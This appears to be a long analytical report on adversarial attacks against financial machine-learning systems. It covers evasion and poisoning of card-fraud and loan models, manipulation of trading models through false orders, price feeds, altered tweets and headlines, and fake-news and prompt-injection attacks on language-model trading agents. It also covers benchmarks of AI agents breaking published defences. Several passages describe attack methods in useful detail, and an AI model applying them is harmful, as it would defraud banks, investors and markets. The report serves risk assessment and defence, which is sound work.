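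Even the best attacks had only a slight effect on models the attackers could not see. But other contestants had built those models to resist attack, whereas the visible model had no special protection, so the difference may be due partly to the defences and partly to the secrecy. Fursov's attackers also lacked full access but did much better, and the model they attacked was undefended.

### Why card fraud is a difficult target

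The experiments so far gave attackers help that a card thief would rarely have. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, raised this as a general objection to applying standard attacks to card fraud. One of the four authors worked at Worldline, a payments company.

The researchers began with derived features, such as a card's weekly total. A standard attack might find that a payment would pass if this total were lower, but the thief can't lower it. A fraud model may also use inputs that the thief can neither see nor change, such as the number of recent frauds at a shop's card terminal, which the cardholder doesn't know either.

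Each attempt also uses up a scarce resource. The thief has to steal, clone or buy a card, the bank's automatic checks limit how often the card can be used, and a suspicious payment may get it blocked. The thief also can't be sure that an accepted payment has escaped detection, because an investigator may review it and block the card hours later.

Banks retrain their models as customers' habits change. Researchers often ignore this because an attacker who can send thousands of queries a minute will finish before the model changes. A thief with a limited supply of cards has to work more slowly, and what was true of the model last month may no longer be true.

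The paper does not conclude that card-fraud models are safe. It points out that a criminal with an unlimited supply of cards could use each one once, which would remove the problem of delayed feedback, and could work fast enough to stay ahead of the model's retraining. It leaves open how many cards an attacker would need to become a realistic threat.

Some later work does not address the objection. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a public set of 284,807 European card payments. The attack reduced the share of frauds that a logistic regression caught from 92% to 56%. The researchers then tested the 36 records on which it had succeeded against a random forest that had not been used in the attack, and 34 of them escaped detection again. The paper concludes that an attack built on one kind of model can defeat a very different one.

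But the publishers of that dataset had blended most of the original fields into 28 anonymous numbers to protect customers' privacy. The attack raised or lowered every feature by 2.2, whatever its units. In the printed example, the time of the payment moved by 2.2 seconds, the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53, and one of the anonymous numbers rose from 0.57 to 2.77. The attack therefore barely changed the time and amount, which a thief controls, and relied mostly on changes to the 28 numbers, which no thief can set directly. Both models were also trained on the same data. Carminati and colleagues gave their standard attacks much the same advantages, and only 16% of the records transferred, so an outsider could not expect a rate of 94% on the strength of this result.

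*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious answer to the objection, which three of its researchers had helped to raise. It presents an attack designed around what a thief can actually know and change. The researchers divided the features of each payment into those the attacker controls, those the attacker knows but cannot change and those the attacker cannot see. The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a reward.

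For each stolen card, the program reads the known features and chooses values for the controllable ones. It submits the payment and receives a reward of 1 if the detector accepts it or 0 if the detector blocks it. It then adjusts its strategy before the next card. The program has no separate practice phase, so a good attack has to balance trying new combinations against repeating ones that have worked. It needs no training data from the bank, no surrogate model and no record of the victim's spending.

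The most realistic test used simulated card payments and gave the attacker no access to anything derived from the customer's or terminal's history. The targets were a random forest and a neural network that each missed a little under a fifth of ordinary fraud. Over 4,000 attempts, the attack program got 28% of its payments past the random forest, while a simpler method that chose typical-looking values and learned nothing got 26% past. Against the neural network, the program succeeded 80% of the time over the first 300 attempts and 97% over all 4,000, compared with 33% for the simpler method.

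These figures partly show how many cards an attacker needs. With 300 cards, a thief facing this neural network would have lost about 60 and made purchases with the other 240. A thief facing the random forest would have gone through 4,000 cards, lost nearly 2,900 and learned almost nothing useful. A bank's choice between two detectors that perform equally well when not under attack could matter more than anything the attacker does.

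The researchers ran the program with the same settings on every dataset, which suggests that it doesn't need expert tuning. They also said it was no immediate threat to any real system. The program cannot yet handle categorical fields, such as the type of merchant. The simulated detectors didn't limit how often payments could arrive, and no investigators stepped in later to block cards that had passed. The attack handles hidden features and a limited supply of cards well, but delayed feedback and changing models are still open problems.

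Delay matters even more in money-laundering detection, which none of these experiments tested. A launderer rarely finds out quickly whether a transfer has raised an alert, so a program that learns from acceptances would have almost nothing to learn from.

### Building the rules into the attack

Researchers have two ways to keep a simulated attack within a real attacker's limits. They can let the attack change anything and then discard the impossible records, or they can build the limits into the attack so that it never produces such records. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the same models and data, and found that the choice of method can reverse the conclusion about whether a model is safe.

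FraudBench is a set of standard tests on four public datasets: the European card payments that Fok and colleagues used, 590,540 online payments known as IEEE-CIS, about 1.3 million loans from the American lender Lending Club, and a set of simulated card payments called Sparkov. In the main attack, the attacker has full knowledge of a neural network and refines the changes to the data over ten steps. The attacker can change each numerical field by at most 0.1 standard deviations, a small fraction of the normal variation between customers.

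The simplest version of the attack ignores all rules. The second uses a checker to discard altered records that could not exist. The third repairs the record after each of the ten steps, so that the attack continues from a valid record. The fourth also makes these repairs, but multiplies each proposed change by a mutability mask, a list of ones and zeros. The zeros cancel changes to features that the attacker cannot touch, such as credit-bureau records.

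The loan data show why repair matters. A Lending Club record includes the amount borrowed, the interest rate, the term and the monthly instalment, and the first three determine the fourth:

instalment = *L* × *r*(1 + *r*)ⁿ / ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1)

where *L* is the loan, *r* the monthly interest rate and *n* the number of months. For a $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months, the instalment is $332.14. Suppose that the attack lowers the loan to $9,500 to make it look safer. The correct instalment is now $315.54, and a record that still shows $332.14 is arithmetically impossible. A lender's software could reject it before the model ever saw it. An attack that changes each field separately will almost always break the formula. The repaired version simply recalculates the instalment after each step.

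The table gives the number of altered records that changed the model's prediction and satisfied all the rules. The numbers are averages over three runs, so they include fractions.

| Dataset | Impossible records discarded afterwards | Rules built into the attack | Rules built in, with mutability mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

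The Lending Club model looks almost invulnerable in the first column only because most of the records that fooled it were invalid and were discarded afterwards. With the rules built in, 73% of the records that changed the prediction were valid, which implies about 2,830 changed predictions in total, almost exactly the number with the mask.

Freezing some fields increased the number of successes on Lending Club, probably because it prevented errors that the repair step missed. The repair step dealt only with the instalment formula, so the attack could still break other rules, such as the rule that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. Once the mask froze the credit-bureau fields, the attack could no longer break those rules, and the fields that borrowers influence, such as income and the size and purpose of the loan, were still enough to change the prediction. The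 Lending Club model resembles the first bank in the worked example.

IEEE-CIS resembles the second. Once the attack could produce valid records, it succeeded 93.7 times on average, but most of those successes depended on fields that belong to the payment platform. The mask ruled these out, and the average fell to 4.3. PR-AUC summarises how well a model catches real frauds without raising false alarms, and a perfect model scores 1. The IEEE-CIS model scored 0.433 with no attack and 0.079 under the attack with built-in rules. With the mask in place it scored 0.412, so a realistic attacker hardly affected it.

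The counts include every changed prediction, whether the model now rejects a good borrower or accepts a bad one, although only the second would interest a fraudster. The main attack also assumes full knowledge of a neural network, but many lenders use decision trees.

FraudBench tested trees separately, with an attack that needs only the model's outputs and ignores the rules. On Lending Club, the attack changed about 290 predictions by XGBoost and 2,797 by the neural network. Together with the random forest's results against Carminati and colleagues and in *FRAUD-RLA*, this suggests that trees are often harder to evade, though they are not immune. On the European card payments, XGBoost kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under that attack but fell to 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions. FraudBench ran HopSkipJump on only some of the data because the attack takes so much computing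 time, and again set no rules about what a cardholder could change.

The main reservation in the paper is that the limit of 0.1 standard deviations, though it makes experiments easy to compare, does not account for what each change costs in money. Overstating income costs a dishonest applicant nothing and could go well beyond the limit, while asking for a smaller loan costs the applicant part of the proceeds. A single limit may therefore understate how far applicants would inflate their income and overstate the appeal of asking for a smaller loan. The limit also rules out switching from one category to another, which a real thief can do by using a different card. A change of 0.1 is never enough to turn one card type into another, so the repair step restores the original.

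FraudBench therefore addresses part of the 2023 objection, because its attacks produce valid records and its mask limits changes to fields that an attacker might control. But it treats each dataset as a fixed collection of separate records and does not model retraining, delayed feedback or a limited supply of cards. Those omissions are serious for card payments, and even apart from them, the IEEE-CIS result is not promising for attackers.

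The objection is weaker for loans. An applicant supplies much of the information, and one approved application can bring in the whole loan. Lending Club's records are public, so an attacker could start training a surrogate for a similar lender's model with more than a million real loans and their outcomes. Carminati and colleagues thought obtaining such data was the hardest part of attacking a bank. However, the applicant does not get repeated feedback, because each attempt takes a full application, and lenders can check a stated income or compare new applications with earlier ones.

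### Defences and their price

The best-supported defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model, adds the successful attack records to the training data with their correct labels and retrains it. On Lending Club, the most exposed dataset in FraudBench, the attack with rules and mask cut the undefended neural network's PR-AUC from 0.308 to 0.105. Adversarial training raised it to 0.316 under the same attack, recovering all the lost performance. The gains were smaller on the other two datasets with realistic rules, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov.

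Input validation, a simpler defence, did not help. The team's version pulled any value more than three standard deviations from the mean back to that limit. It left the Lending Club score at 0.105 and lowered the other two scores. This is unsurprising because the attack moved each value by at most 0.1 standard deviations and did not need extreme values. Combining three different models also failed, scoring 0.030 under attack on IEEE-CIS, far below the single undefended network.

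Fursov and colleagues had similar success with adversarial training on purchase histories. For most of their attacks, about 15,000 added examples were enough to make the model resistant. They also trained a separate detector to recognise manipulated histories, and its accuracy was at least 96% when the purchases had been added at the end. Manipulations were hardest to detect when they replaced purchases in the middle of the history with plausible alternatives, but a customer could not do this without access to the bank's records.

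That accuracy would be less impressive in practice, where almost all applicants are honest. The researchers tested the detector on equal numbers of real and manipulated histories. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest applicants, a lender with 100,000 of them would have to deal with 1,000 false alarms, perhaps to catch a handful of attackers.

In these tests, the adversarially trained model faced the same kind of attack that it had trained on. Lunghi and colleagues noted in their 2023 paper that training against one type of change typically gives no guarantee against others, and that making a model more robust tends to make it less accurate. A bank with a less accurate model would miss more frauds and annoy more customers every day, even if nobody attacked the model. If such attacks are rare, the defence could easily cost more than it saves.

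*FRAUD-RLA* describes another approach, then still in development, which trains a model to rely mainly on features that the attacker cannot control or see. This would make the first bank in the worked example more like the second. It should work against new kinds of attack, because it limits the attacker's influence rather than preparing for a particular method. But the amount and time of a payment also help detect ordinary fraud, so a model that gave them little weight would miss some of it.

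### Poisoning through accepted payments

A successful evasion may also make the next one easier. Carminati and colleagues pointed out that an undetected fraud can end up among the supposedly legitimate payments on which a bank retrains its model. The model then learns to treat similar payments as normal.

A simplified example shows how this could build up. Suppose a model blocks any transfer more than one and a half times as large as the biggest one it accepted in the previous month. If that was £1,000, the limit is £1,500. An attacker sends £1,500, which raises the limit to £2,250 when the model is retrained. Sending £2,250 the next month raises the limit to £3,375, and sending £3,375 the month after that raises it to just over £5,000. Each payment is within the limit when the attacker sends it. A real model learns from thousands of payments at once, so it would shift in the same direction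 but much more slowly.

This attack requires everything the original evasion attack required, and the fraud must also stay undiscovered until the bank retrains its model. That second condition is hard to meet because a victim who notices missing money will usually complain, and the bank can then label the payment as fraud, which teaches the model to recognise the attacker's method. Carminati and colleagues proposed the attack as future work in their 2020 paper but did not test it there.

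Lunghi and colleagues doubted that the attack would be practical, because banks process so many payments that even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to add enough false ones to make a difference. But they suggested that a model that has to keep up with changing habits may give recent payments much more weight than old ones, so an attacker would have to outweigh only the recent ones. The retraining experiment by Zhan and colleagues relied on the same kind of gradual influence, but with far less data than a bank handles.

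The volume of payments gives less protection to a model that keeps a separate profile of each customer, as BankSealer does. In the Milan experiments, customers with more than five payments a month averaged about 18. A few extra payments could noticeably change what looks normal for one such customer, even if they had no measurable effect on the bank's overall model.

A bank can guard against this by waiting before it trains on a payment, so that the victim has time to dispute it. A longer wait catches more of the poisoned records but leaves the model further behind customers' current habits. Waiting also doesn't catch frauds that nobody reports, such as payments too small for the victim to notice or transfers between accounts that the attackers control.

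## Trading algorithms: experiments and market events

Outsiders can influence many trading models without breaking in, because the models use public orders and news as inputs. Researchers have found several ways to mislead such models, but they have seldom measured whether an attacker would make money.

### Misleading orders

An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted, with a price and a number of shares for each. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, attacked models that use the book to predict how a price will move over the next ten seconds. The models' input was an average of the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices, weighted by size:

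average = Σ(price × shares) / Σ(shares)

Suppose an order book contains one offer to buy 1,000 shares at $9.00 and one offer to sell 1,000 at $9.02. The average price, weighted by number of shares, is $9.01. If an attacker offers to buy another 1,000 at $9.00, the average falls to about $9.007, although no shares have been traded. By adding offers at chosen moments, an attacker can create a false price trend.

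The researchers used Nasdaq data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. Each model received one minute of averages and predicted a rise, a fall or little change. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Even profitable models typically beat guessing by only a few percentage points.

In the first experiment, the attacker knew the model, the right answer and the whole minute of market data in advance. The researchers called this scenario entirely unrealistic, since no trader knows the next minute's prices. Small orders, which made up 0.4% of the shares on the book and would have required about $24,000 in capital, cut one neural network's accuracy on Ford from 37% to 7%. Random orders worth more than $2 million cut its accuracy by only about three points, so the placement of the orders mattered far more than their total value.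 Nvidia was much harder to attack because its shares cost more and traded in lower volumes.

They then used a surrogate model to compute a fixed sequence of orders in advance and replayed it against other models. For Ford stock, the sequence produced the attacker's chosen prediction in 12% to 40% of the cases that those models would otherwise have got right. The orders made up about 1% of the order book.

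The attacks in the first experiment cost an average of less than $1 before fees, because the attacker's shares gained value about as often as they lost it. But the simulation replayed historical data, so other traders never reacted to the false orders, and it did not measure the attacker's profit. An attacker can profit from a forced prediction only if the victim then trades enough to move the price and the attacker is fast enough to exploit a move that lasts seconds.

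### Spoofing and the Norwegian day traders

Human traders had been doing something similar for years by spoofing, which means placing orders they intended to cancel in order to give a false impression of supply or demand. The United States banned spoofing in 2010. Goldblum and colleagues describe spoof orders as simple adversarial perturbations made by hand, and some of the attacks they computed resembled spoof orders.

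Prosecutions show that traders can profit from false orders, which the experiment did not settle. In 2015 a federal jury in Chicago convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader whose software placed large orders and withdrew them within a fraction of a second. He had made more than $1 million in about three months. In 2020 JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing by its traders in the markets for metals and US government debt. Neither case establishes that the orders deceived a machine-learning model, since a person who saw a large offer to sell would also expect the price to fall.

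In 2007 and 2008, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, exploited an algorithm that Timber Hill, part of the American broker Interactive Brokers, used to trade on the Oslo exchange. They noticed that the algorithm adjusted its price after each trade by an amount that did not depend on the trade's size.

An invented example shows why that was a mistake. Suppose the algorithm sells at 10 kroner and raises its price by 0.10 after every purchase. A trader buys 5,000 shares at 10 kroner, which moves the price to 10.10. Five more purchases of ten shares each move it to 10.60. If the algorithm will buy at about the same price, the trader can sell the 5,000 shares back for a profit of roughly 3,000 kroner.

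An Oslo court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010, but they won on appeal, and their acquittal became final in 2012. All of their trades were real, unlike a spoofer's orders.

Ordinary manipulation deceives any person or program that relies on the false information. In adversarial machine learning, an attacker chooses an input because of how a learned model processes it, and a careful person with the same information would not make the same mistake. By that definition, most spoofing is ordinary manipulation. The Norwegians' method was adversarial, since they studied a black-box algorithm through its responses and found an input it handled badly. But the algorithm's weakness was a crude pricing rule, and they needed no machine learning to find it. The order sequences that Goldblum and colleagues computed are adversarial machine learning, although a regulator might well prosecute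 them as spoofing.

### A false price feed

In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) assumed that the attacker could change the prices a trading program receives. They trained three kinds of neural network on minute-by-minute prices of large American companies from 2017 and early 2018. Each network used the past 25 minutes of prices to predict whether a share would rise or fall over the next five minutes, and was right about two-thirds of the time.

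The attacker cannot know the next price, so the researchers looked for one small pattern that would work whenever the attacker added it to the feed. They found patterns that changed the share price by about 0.02%, or roughly 27 cents on a $1,100 share. With the pattern added, the networks predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average, even though the price fell in half of the test cases. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

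A pattern built for one network worked about as well on the other two. The researchers thought this was probably because all three had learned from the same data, condensed into the same 17 inputs. Trading firms keep their data and inputs secret, so the result applies more to traders who share open-source code than to hedge funds.

The main difficulty is getting into the feed. The attacker has to be a dishonest broker, compromise an honest one or intercept the data on its way to the trader. Because the false price exists only in that feed, the attacker gains nothing unless the victims' trades move the real price, and the researchers did not test whether they would. A criminal with that much access to a broker might do better by trading from customers' accounts.

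The technical defences worked poorly. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to about 70%, but the model's accuracy on genuine data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%, which would remove much of the model's value. Comparing prices from several brokers is simpler and should expose the false feed, though it requires extra subscriptions and adds some delay.

### Tweets and headlines

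An attacker who targets social media needs no access to a broker. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, took real tweets about 88 companies and simulated an attacker reposting one with a single word changed. In one example, a tweet said that details of a company's plan were "expected to be filled in". Changing "filled" to "exercised" switched the prediction for the share from a rise to a fall.

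The attack reversed 12% to 20% of three models' correct predictions. Changing a word at random reversed 5% to 12%, so some of the effect came simply from adding another tweet.

The researchers also simulated an investor who started with $10,000 and followed one model for about two years. The attack cost this investor an extra $3,200. But even without the attack, the investor finished with about $7,500, and few people would keep using a model that had lost a quarter of their money. One of the researchers said in IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* that a manipulator doesn't need access to an investor's model or data. The experiment did not demonstrate that, because the researchers chose the attack's words by running calculations on the model they were attacking.

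A later experiment removed this advantage. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines in ways that no reader would see. One method replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic letters, so the software failed to link the story to the company. The other inserted the words "losses and layoffs" in a form that web browsers hide but a language model still processes. The attacker knew one of the ten shares the system traded and could change headlines about it on a single day.

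The simulated system started with $1 million and earned 19.2% over 14 months without an attack. The Cyrillic letters defeated the software on 99% of headlines. One day of altered headlines reduced the final return by 3.67 percentage points on average, or about $37,000, but the effect varied widely by day. An attack on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024 reduced the return by 17.7 points, while one on Nvidia headlines the next day increased it by 4.6 points.

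That spread suggests that much of the damage depended on luck. A single missed or mistaken trade changed how much money the system had for later trades, and the attacker could not know which of those would do well. An attacker who wants to hurt a competitor might accept that uncertainty, but one who wants a profit has no obvious way to collect the money the victim fails to earn. The attacker also needs access to a publisher or to the connection between publisher and trader. Software that converts unusual letters to standard ones and removes hidden text would stop both methods.

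### Language models that place trades

Some private investors now let language models make their trades. American brokers began offering this in 2026, and Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September. An attacker may be able to mislead these models with a false story, without inserting invisible characters into the text.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested attacks on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to decide whether to buy, sell or hold 15 American stocks. The attacker could only post text that reached the agent's news feed. Invented news and market signals changed 62% of decisions, while prompt injection changed 14%. Two posts of about 30 words, one reporting that a chief executive had been arrested and the other that a finance chief had admitted revenue was inflated, changed the decision on every stock in every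 run.

The attack's success depended more on the story's wording than on its claim. When the researchers removed the named source or the urgent phrasing from the arrest story, its success rate in a test on one share fell from 100% to zero. This puts the attack close to the border between ordinary and adversarial manipulation. A person might also believe a well-written report that a chief executive had been arrested, but would be unlikely to ignore it completely because it lacked the word "breaking".

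A more capable model gave only partial protection. GPT-5 still changed its decision in 45% of tests with five of the strongest attacks. Having three separate analysts report to an aggregator before the trading model decided helped more, cutting the attacks' success rate from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated each other, the rate was still 74%, because the false story became their apparent consensus.

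The paper also estimates how much an attacker could earn. Each agent controlled $20,000, half of it borrowed, and a successful post made it trade about $16,000 in the attacker's chosen direction. Someone who traded just ahead of it might make around $10. If 10,000 identical agents reacted to the same post, they would place $160 million of orders and the attacker might make $100,000. This is a rough calculation, and real customers hold different shares and give their agents different instructions. The attacker would also need capital and a brokerage account, which the experiment did not allow.

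Manipulated agents do not always lose money. When the researchers repeated a false but favorable story day after day in a rising market, the manipulated accounts finished an average of $1,309 ahead of the others. In a separate test, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports that agents gave news as a reason for 29% of their decisions, yet did no worse when the experimenters removed the headlines or replaced them with another company's. An owner might therefore be able to prevent this kind of attack by removing news from an agent's inputs, without measurably reducing returns.

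In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) also examined what many agents would do to a market. They gave three newer models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, an unsourced report that a company was under investigation. The OpenAI model sold in 77% of cases and the other two always sold, nearly always selling the whole holding.

They then put agents that behaved this way into a simulated market for one share. The false headline made the share price fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200 and all runs with 300. The price recovered within minutes, but an attacker who had bet against the share beforehand could have profited from the fall.

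Three hundred agents is a small number, and it depends on the design of the simulation. Each agent held 300 shares worth $100 each, so together they held $9 million of a stock that, by the researchers' comparison, traded thinly. Nearly all of them received the headline, and they all acted within four minutes. For a company as large as Apple, the number would be far higher. Requiring a second source before an agent could act on the news eliminated the effect.

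### Real hoaxes and real prices

The three models also received old hoaxes, including a false press release from August 2000 about Emulex, a maker of computer-networking equipment. All three sold every time. In 2000, the hoax wiped $2.2 billion off Emulex's value in 16 minutes. The hoaxer had bet against the shares and made a profit, though the FBI arrested him within a week. No language model was trading at the time, so this kind of fraud can be profitable without one.

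Reactions to the false Associated Press tweet of 2013 were less uniform. The DeepSeek model sold in 99% of cases, while OpenAI's nearly always held, usually responding that the news needed confirmation. Google's model sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, often because it recognised the famous hoax, which it could not do with a new one. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96%.

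Three false reports have moved the whole American market since 2013:

| Date | False report | Market move | Role of automated trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2013 | Explosions at the White House, from the hacked Associated Press account | The S&P 500 index lost about $136 billion, just under 1%, and recovered within minutes | Widely suspected, but nobody has published a count of the programs that read the tweet |
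| 22 May 2023 | An image, apparently made with AI, of an explosion near the Pentagon | The index slipped about 0.3% and recovered within minutes | Unknown |
| 7 April 2025 | The White House was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs | The index swung from a loss to a gain of more than 3% within minutes, then fell back after a denial | Unknown, but television and news agencies repeated the report to human traders |

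The 2013 fall took 60 seconds according to Xie and colleagues, and three minutes according to Wang and Saxena. Either would be quick for people, which is why many observers blamed computers. But the speed of the fall is not enough to determine what the computers were responding to. A program that sells because prices are falling has not misread a tweet, and may never have received it. To establish that news-reading software started the fall, an investigator would need records of who sold first and what information their systems had used.

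The false 2025 report seems to have come from a misreading of a television interview with a White House adviser, not from an attack. It moved the market far more than the other two because investors were anxious for news about tariffs and a pause was plausible. The president announced one two days later. A model that bought on the report treated it as true, as did the journalists who repeated it.

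These moves would have been difficult to turn into large profits. Someone who bet $10 million against the index just before the Pentagon image appeared, and closed the bet at the lowest point, would have made about $30,000 before costs. The same bet in 2013 would have made a little under $100,000. Hoaxes about single companies offer much larger profits; Emulex, for example, lost over half its value. Fraudsters attempt them even though investigators can look for anyone who bet against the company just before the story appeared. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) cites a false report about Farmland Partners, an American owner of farmland. The people behind the report had bet against the company's shares before it was published.

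### Whether false information deserved the highest rating

In 2019, FireEye rated false information high and its four other scenarios lower. That ranking was reasonable because false reports, such as the Emulex press release and the Associated Press tweet, had already moved prices within minutes. FireEye had no comparable case for a poisoned trade simulator or a distorted merger model.

The rating is harder to defend as an absolute measure. The table contains two apparently deliberate hoaxes in 13 years, or about 15% a year, which is "highly unlikely" on the British yardstick. Both briefly damaged the whole market, although investors who sold at the bottom did not recover their losses. Hoaxes about single companies are a stronger reason for a high rating, because they do more harm to the companies they name and give the hoaxer a better chance of profit.

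FireEye had good reason to be highly confident that false news moves markets, but not that AI systems would cause the panic. Its main evidence was the 2013 fall, and nobody had shown how much of that selling came from software that had analysed the tweet. In the 2026 experiments, commercial language models sold on false reports that a cautious person would check, which supplies part of the missing evidence. However, these experiments were simulations, and the agents now trading for private investors control little money compared with the whole market. An attack through these agents is most plausible in the shares of a small company that many of them hold.

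## Tests of how much attack work AI can do

Trained researchers designed the laboratory attacks described so far. FireEye assumed in its low 2019 ratings that few criminals could do the same. AI systems now write software and run experiments, so a criminal who cannot hire a researcher may be able to use AI instead.

An attacker needs four things to fool a bank's model: skill, computing power, data and feedback. Designing and implementing the attack takes mathematical and coding skill. Training a surrogate model and searching for inputs that fool it take computing power. The surrogate will be realistic only if it is trained on data resembling the bank's, including labels that record which past payments were fraudulent. Without feedback from the bank's system, the attacker cannot tell whether an attack that works on the surrogate also works on the target. AI can supply the skill directly, but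 a language model has no access to information such as which payments a particular bank blocked last month.

Free software already supplied some of the necessary skill when FireEye wrote. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automating robustness tests, cites a 2018 description of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library the Sony team later used against a loan model. It also cites RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, and garak, Nvidia's program for probing language models. These libraries contain standard attacks, but someone still has to adapt them to the target, as the Sony team did by correcting the rejection threshold. Few people could do this in 2019, and it is the part a coding agent might now take over.

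### Breaking published defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break defences against evasion on their own, which Nicholas Carlini and his co-author Florian Tramèr had spent years doing by hand. The benchmark contains 75 image classifiers whose developers had tried to make them resist manipulated images, for example by adversarial training or by adding a filter to reject such images.

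Twenty-four of the 75 defences are simplified exercises from a Google self-study course, whose creators wrote the code to be easy to read. The other 51 use real research code. To find them, the researchers narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 that described sufficiently different defences and had public code. They could run the code from only 46 of those papers, mostly because the rest relied on outdated libraries or lacked instructions.

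For each defence, an agent received the source code, a working version of the classifier and 1,000 images. It had to return altered images, changing each pixel by no more than a set amount (about 3% of the brightness range for colour photographs). It could make unlimited attempts. The agent succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that worked through the four steps a human expert would take. The table shows the progress of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that did best on real code.

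| Step | Real defences on which the agent completed it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Rewrite the model so that software can calculate how each pixel affects the answer | 22 |
| Change the image once in the direction that should mislead the model, and check that it does | 13 |
| Repeat in many small steps until the model fails | 11 |

Of the agent's 40 failures, 29 came in the first two steps, before it had tried to mislead the model. These were largely software engineering failures. The code for 16 of the defences used an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and no language model broke any of them because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would have been 31% instead of 21%.

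The low scores in March 2025 therefore reflect the models' trouble with messy code more than any difficulty with the mathematics of evasion. The models got even these scores with some help from the researchers, who had divided the task into the right steps. A criminal using a general-purpose agent at that time would probably have made no progress.

*AutoAdvExBench* in its later conference version has higher scores:

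| Attacker | Simplified exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first version gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on real code as 13% in the text and 17% beside a chart, but the gap between exercises and real code is large with either figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences, so a test made only of exercises would have missed most of the improvement.

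These results are out of date. The benchmark's public results table, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody seems to have published scores for the models of 2026. Those models are much better at working with large, untidy codebases, where most of the attacks failed, so the 37% is best treated as a minimum for what AI can do today.

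### Research skill in 2026

An attacker whose first attempt fails has to decide what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested planned the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. The coding agent was the same in every run, and each run could use up to 40 hours on one high-end processor.

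The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They scored each model by how efficiently it used computing time, so a model that matched the expert's final result in half the time scored 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay. On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and is newer than any model in the table above, scored 0.14. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, took over a year to double.

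None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new idea. The models adjusted known methods, combined them or, less often, modified one of their parts. But the human experts' submissions contained no new ideas either, and few attacks on a bank would require one. The laboratory attacks on fraud and credit models mostly adapted known methods to financial records. However, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues report in *Claudini* (2026) that AI agents have devised attack algorithms stronger than the published ones.

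The models were worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Failing to repeat tests would also hurt an attacker who was testing a bank with a few dozen stolen cards, since a payment may get through by chance.

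### Cheaper models that anyone can download

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their best models on their own computers, where they can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban customers. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks outright. These controls are less reliable against attacks on models than against requests for a computer virus, for example, because a bank's own testers also ask for inputs that fool a loan model, and may use the same words as attackers.

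A criminal can avoid the controls by using an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The controls on a new capability therefore last roughly as long as open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

Recent estimates of that lag, mostly from tests of hacking ability, are all in months:

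- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.
- In October, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, found a lag of 6 to 7 months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. The best closed models scored 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.
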